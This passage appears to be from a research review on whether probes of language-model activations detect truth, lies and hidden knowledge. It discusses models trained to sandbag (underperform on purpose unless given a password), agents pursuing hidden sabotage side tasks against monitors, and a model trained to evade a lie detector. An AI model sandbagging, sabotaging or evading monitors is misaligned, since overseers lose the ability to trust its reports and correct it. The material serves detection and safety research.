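Some withholding leaves evidence in the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a test that psychologists use to identify people who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 16 or fewer is about 2%. A person who does much worse than chance must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, so the test can miss them.

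Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether probes could help detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained three harmless models and two that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify the two sandbaggers. The first team could use the password to show that those models still had the ability.

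The second team used probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. On many tests, the probes gave clearly higher scores to Cedar, one of the sandbaggers. Later analysis showed that the probe scores were higher when Cedar underperformed than when the password unlocked its abilities, even after accounting for whether its answers were right. The team had missed this information when reading Cedar's transcripts.

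The probes failed on the other sandbagger, and harmless habits of style raised false alarms in one of the honest models. Another honest model looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. When it was not allowed to retrain the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed Cedar and misclassified all three honest models as sandbaggers. Five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

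Models with password-dependent behavior may not represent themselves as hiding anything, so they may be a poor test of a deception probe. The mathematics sandbaggers from Cooney and colleagues offer better evidence of a hidden belief, because their written reasoning included a plan to underperform on 94% of new mathematics questions. But the improved probes from Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUC of only 0.63 on one of these models when it denied underperforming, rising to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. The example may have made the model represent its goal more clearly, but it also put evidence of the goal into the text.

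Detectors that read only text have trouble with underperformance too. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labeled examples of models telling the truth or lying in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUC reached 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and sandbagging was the hardest kind to detect when training left it out. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning, which leaves a probe little room to improve. However, the labels were uncertain, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them.

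### Catching lies without too many false alarms

A detector with a high AUC can still miss many lies when its false-alarm rate is kept acceptably low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests AI agents that use software tools under pressure, a linear probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained such statements when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

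These figures compare whole runs with single turns, which makes false alarms look rarer than they are. If harmless runs had 20 turns and each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of those runs would trigger at least one. Also, Gemini produced the runs, but the probe read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, through which the researchers replayed them. The probe could therefore have detected only what GLM could work out from the text, and nothing that Gemini knew but had kept out of it.

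Detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate also depend heavily on how researchers set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies in a role-playing test with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

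The strongest evidence that probes can outperform monitors that read text comes from tests of sabotage by agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues instructed agents to complete a hidden side task along with their main task, and tested whether monitors could identify the steps that served it. In 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set the thresholds on the same harmless steps they used for the test, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on other data.

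The text monitors had no access to the agents' reasoning or system prompts, whereas the probe read activations that could reflect the instruction to pursue the side task. Detecting the instruction alone would not have been enough, because steps before the side task began counted as harmless. But an agent that turned to sabotage on its own would have no such instruction in its context, so the probe might have less to detect.

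## What a successful probe does not establish

When a probe predicts a label on new questions, the activations must contain some information about that label. High accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the information, that the model computed the label without the probe's help, or that the label stands for truth. Nor does a probe's failure alone show that the information is absent. Other experiments can support some of these conclusions.

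### Information that the model may not use

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They put earlier steps into the conversation as if the model had already answered them, and in some versions they made one of those answers wrong. The errors included results that were 1 too high or ten times too large, and sums where the problem called for a product.

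A linear probe predicted whether the conversation contained a planted error. The researchers then checked whether the probe's score also predicted which errors would spoil the final answer. The last column shows the best of several uncertainty measures computed from the model's output probabilities.

| Model | Probe AUC, planted error | Probe AUC, spoiled answer | Best output AUC, planted error |
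|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probe detected nearly every error but could not tell which ones mattered. Without reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Every case in that test contained a planted error, so little in the training of a probe that detects planted errors would have led it to rank the cases by their consequences. A probe trained to predict spoiled answers might have done better. The choice of comparison group also weakens the result. An answer counted as spoiled if the model solved the problem without the planted error and failed with it. Since the models solved only 13% to 31% of the problems without an error, most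 of the other cases were problems they would have failed anyway. The model may have relied on the wrong number in many of those cases too, so even a perfect measure of reliance could have scored poorly.

Detecting the errors may not have required much computation by the model. A probe that averaged the token vectors from before the first layer had an AUC of about 0.91, so many errors could be detected from the words and numbers in the prompt alone. Probes also detected results that were 1 too high, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99, without having been trained on this kind of error. This is better evidence that the model registered the arithmetic.

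Goel and colleagues also tried three ways of acting on the probe's warnings in Qwen2.5-3B, using 65 problems with planted errors.

| Response to a warning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Generate the previous step again | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 |

When the planted error was a wrong unit, generating the step again corrected seven answers and made one correct answer wrong. For all other errors, it corrected 14 and spoiled 15. Sampling was safer but corrected few answers, so no method was best in every case. Generating the step again also cut the share of cases that triggered the probe from nearly 100% to between 32% and 39%, without a matching rise in accuracy, so the planted error often wasn't the immediate cause of the wrong answer. Goel and colleagues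 claim only that a probe can decode the error from the activations, and leave open whether the model uses that information.

Changing the activations tests more directly whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found one direction in Llama-8B's activations that separated true from false across many kinds of statement, and others that worked for only one kind (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*). They steered the model along each direction on 1,024 factual questions and measured the gap in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. The specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07.

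This model therefore does not evidently rely on the direction most useful to a monitor when it answers factual questions. But the researchers steered at only one layer, and the general direction also reflected whether the model was giving in to a user's opinion, which has little to do with factual recall. Even the specific directions mostly strengthened answers the model already favored.

Failed steering doesn't prove that the information goes unused, because the steering method may be too crude. Successful steering can also be misleading if it adds the answer to the activations, as the repairs on look-up tasks did.

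An omission test doesn't require evidence that the model uses the information a probe finds, because the test is partly meant to find information that the model computes but doesn't use. Such evidence matters if one wants to call the information knowledge, or to correct the model's answers by changing that information.

### Knowledge that the probe may supply

A probe learns from labels that the model may never have been given, so some of the information it appears to find in the model may come from the labels. Using control tasks and linear probes limits memorization, but a linear probe can still learn simple facts from the labels. For example, if most statements about Paris in its training set are true, it can learn to score any statement about Paris highly.

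Testing a probe on a topic absent from its training data rules out the possibility that it learned the relevant facts from its labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a probe on city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. The probe then separated true from false answers about subjects such as the shape of the Earth and the Moon landing, with an AUC of 0.976 for Llama 3.3 70B. The training data did not cover these subjects, so the facts must have come from the model.

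A probe's failure to transfer is hard to interpret because the probe may have memorized facts about its training topic, or the model may represent truth differently in different tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to other kinds of tasks. Probes for different tasks also relied on almost entirely different entries of the activation vectors.

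Another safeguard is to use fewer labels. Von Klinski and colleagues tested an earlier probe built from a single pair of examples, in which the model answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe could hardly have learned any facts from that pair, but its AUC was only 0.549, even on the easier version of their test.

The method of Collin Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), learns without labels. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes

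[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from giving both texts a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others. Both terms of the loss are then 0 for every question, although the probe ignores which answer is correct.

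The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. The researchers therefore ran experiments. In one, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two other methods now detected the added word, as did CCS from many of its 50 random starting points.

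Few real data sets contain such an arbitrary signal, so the researchers also tried a more natural one. They added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with the opinion again chosen at random. The methods learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Plots of the activations still showed the sentiment, but less prominently.

Later methods have similar limits. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that every method it tested became less accurate when the data contained a very prominent feature other than the intended one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task designed to be impossible, in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. Its method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good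 poem did not include mentioning the sun.

Using fewer labels makes it less likely that the knowledge comes from the probe rather than the model, but it also gives researchers less control over what the probe finds. Even CCS needs some outside information, because it sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide this in their evaluations.

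### Truth and what people believe

If every label in a training set is correct, each statement labeled "true" is both true and something a well-informed person would believe. Log loss depends on the target only through the labels, so a probe has the same loss whether its target is truth or informed belief, and more data of the same kind cannot show which one it has learned.

Labeling errors that follow a pattern can lead training to favor a probe that tracks what people believe over one that tracks what is true. If people mislabel 2% of statements because of a common misconception, a probe that tracks only truth has a log loss of at least 0.098 nats, while a probe that tracks what people believe can bring its loss close to 0.

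Other properties coincide with truth on any set of statements that people can label. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the examples of being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners.

The latent-knowledge problem concerns the same ambiguity that arises when training a model to answer questions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the original contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from limited evidence.

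Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to make this contrast precise in June 2026. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, and different symbols mark facts about the world, a model's decisions and its rewards. One of their examples is a model that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the readings for temperature, rain and wind, which both the model and its developers see. The developers can base rewards on these readings, so the diagram has arrows from the readings to the reward, but none from sunshine to the reward because nobody measured the sunshine.

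An honest model can give wrong answers, just as a football referee will sometimes make an honest mistake when relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Rewarding correct answers can still encourage honesty, since a model's best guess is the answer it assigns the highest probability of being correct. The difficulty is with questions the evaluator gets wrong.

Another example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. The engineer labels ordinary code correctly but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about such cases:

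- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a model that gives the evaluator's answer.

The second result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any of the models that do equally well in training. Real methods do favor some over others, and they might favor honest models, but this isn't guaranteed. The framework also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

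Both theorems concern feedback on a model's behavior, so they don't directly cover a probe trained on activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback based on a model's internals might help. But if that feedback came from a probe trained on human labels, the probe would have the same ambiguity.

Carefully chosen statements can reduce the ambiguity about what a probe detects. For example, common misconceptions separate truth from popular belief, because experts can label them correctly, but they don't separate truth from what the experts believe.

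### Truth probes on new data

Some probes track something much simpler than human belief. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

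*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the choice of layer matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that form from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and country matched and ignored the word "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both forms well.

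Choosing a better layer did not fix the probes' failures on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the layer contained the information, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without the question.

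Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but had AUCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a true statement counted as the lie because the user had asked for dishonest ones. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUC of 0 on this second kind, so failing there is not a fault in a truth probe.

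A probe trained on all the data sets together did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. So one direction works across all of them, even though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it. This weakens the argument that poor transfer shows models have no general representation of truth. But the result doesn't help someone detect a new kind of lie, because the joint probe needed examples of every kind.

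In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. In the easier test, true answers came with an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the harder test, both kinds of answer followed the character prompt.

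In a third test, the correct answer violated an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. For example, one question asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table lists the probes by their training data and gives their AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
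| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the obedience test, the first five probes mostly preferred the wrong answer in the right format. Their training data had not separated truth from following instructions. The training data for the last probe, which is the researchers' own, included questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so obedience was no longer a reliable proxy for truth.

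The new probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because its training data targeted that weakness. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is more informative because its training included no characters of this kind. But the researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly when not playing a character, so the truth always matched the model's usual answer. The test therefore can't show which one the probe tracks. A reader who knows that the Earth is round could also have judged these answers from the text.

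Other confounding features probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but its AUC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe reads particular activations in a particular way, so its failure is little evidence about the rest of the model. The probe may be reading the wrong layer. In the study by Poulis and colleagues, a probe for the correctness of simple sums had an AUC of about 0.65 at layer 12 but worked well at layer 25. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token position. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, a probe of the last token before the first layer performed exactly at chance, while a probe of the average over all tokens scored 0.91.

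The information may also be in a form that the probe can't read, for example when an answer is right only if two entries of a vector are equal. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes did poorly on harder statements, but could not rule out that the information was encoded nonlinearly or spread over many positions. Liu and colleagues inferred that some information must be encoded nonlinearly, because averaging a linear probe's probabilities with the model's own improved accuracy. But the probe read a vector computed after the candidate answer, while the model's probabilities came from before it, so the improvement may instead have come from combining different information.

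Researchers can make a negative result more informative by testing several layers, positions and types of probe, and by checking that their method detects an implanted signal. Researchers who rely on a negative result also assume that nobody has trained the model to defeat the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) trained a model to evade the paper's own method of reading internal states, which shows that such training can work.

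### When an internal state counts as a belief

Economists can often discover what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts. A language model can't collect the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model, in a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four criteria, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

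- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Capital cities are a suitable test, but disputed theories in physics are not.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a sentence does not change the result, and the representation also works for combinations of sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation works across subjects.
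- **Use.** The model relies on the representation to decide what to output. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

No criterion is enough on its own. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate until they were tested on negated statements. CCS selects for coherence, which many properties other than truth also have. However, researchers can check coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs can't treat "even" and "odd" as both probably true.

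Ying and colleagues found directions that meet different criteria for belief. The general direction was accurate and fairly uniform, but steering along it made factual answers slightly worse. The specific directions had a small effect of the expected kind but were not uniform. On this evidence, neither kind fully qualifies as a belief, though most of the accuracy results came from the 70B model and the steering results from the 8B one.

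Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. If a model stored beliefs about different subjects in different places, Herrmann and Levinstein would still count that as uniform if researchers learned where to look. Other philosophers define belief by behavior and don't require any particular internal representation. On such a view, a probe could provide evidence about a belief, alongside what the model says and does in other situations.

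An omission test can avoid this dispute because it measures only whether activations improve predictions made from the output, but a lie detector can't if a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors generally did better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. The detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on lies that came from training. The researchers concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

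### What probe accuracy is evidence for

Probe accuracy can support a narrower claim if researchers specify the type of probe, the source of the labels and the output view. For example, they might claim that a linear probe of layer 20, trained on 2,000 human-checked answers, lowers log loss on new questions about manufacturers by 0.05 nats compared with a similar predictor that sees all the logits.

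The measured gain could change with the choice of probe, labels or comparison. A more flexible probe might extract more information from the activations or learn more from the labels. Labels from a keyword rule, or a comparison with the text alone, could inflate the gain. Tests of market efficiency are open to similar doubts because they also test an assumed model of expected returns, which is known as the joint-hypothesis problem.

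The narrower claim is still useful, because a developer could use the probe to send doubtful answers about manufacturers to a person for checking, without deciding whether the model believes those answers. Before relying on the probe for another subject, the developer would need checked answers in that subject too.
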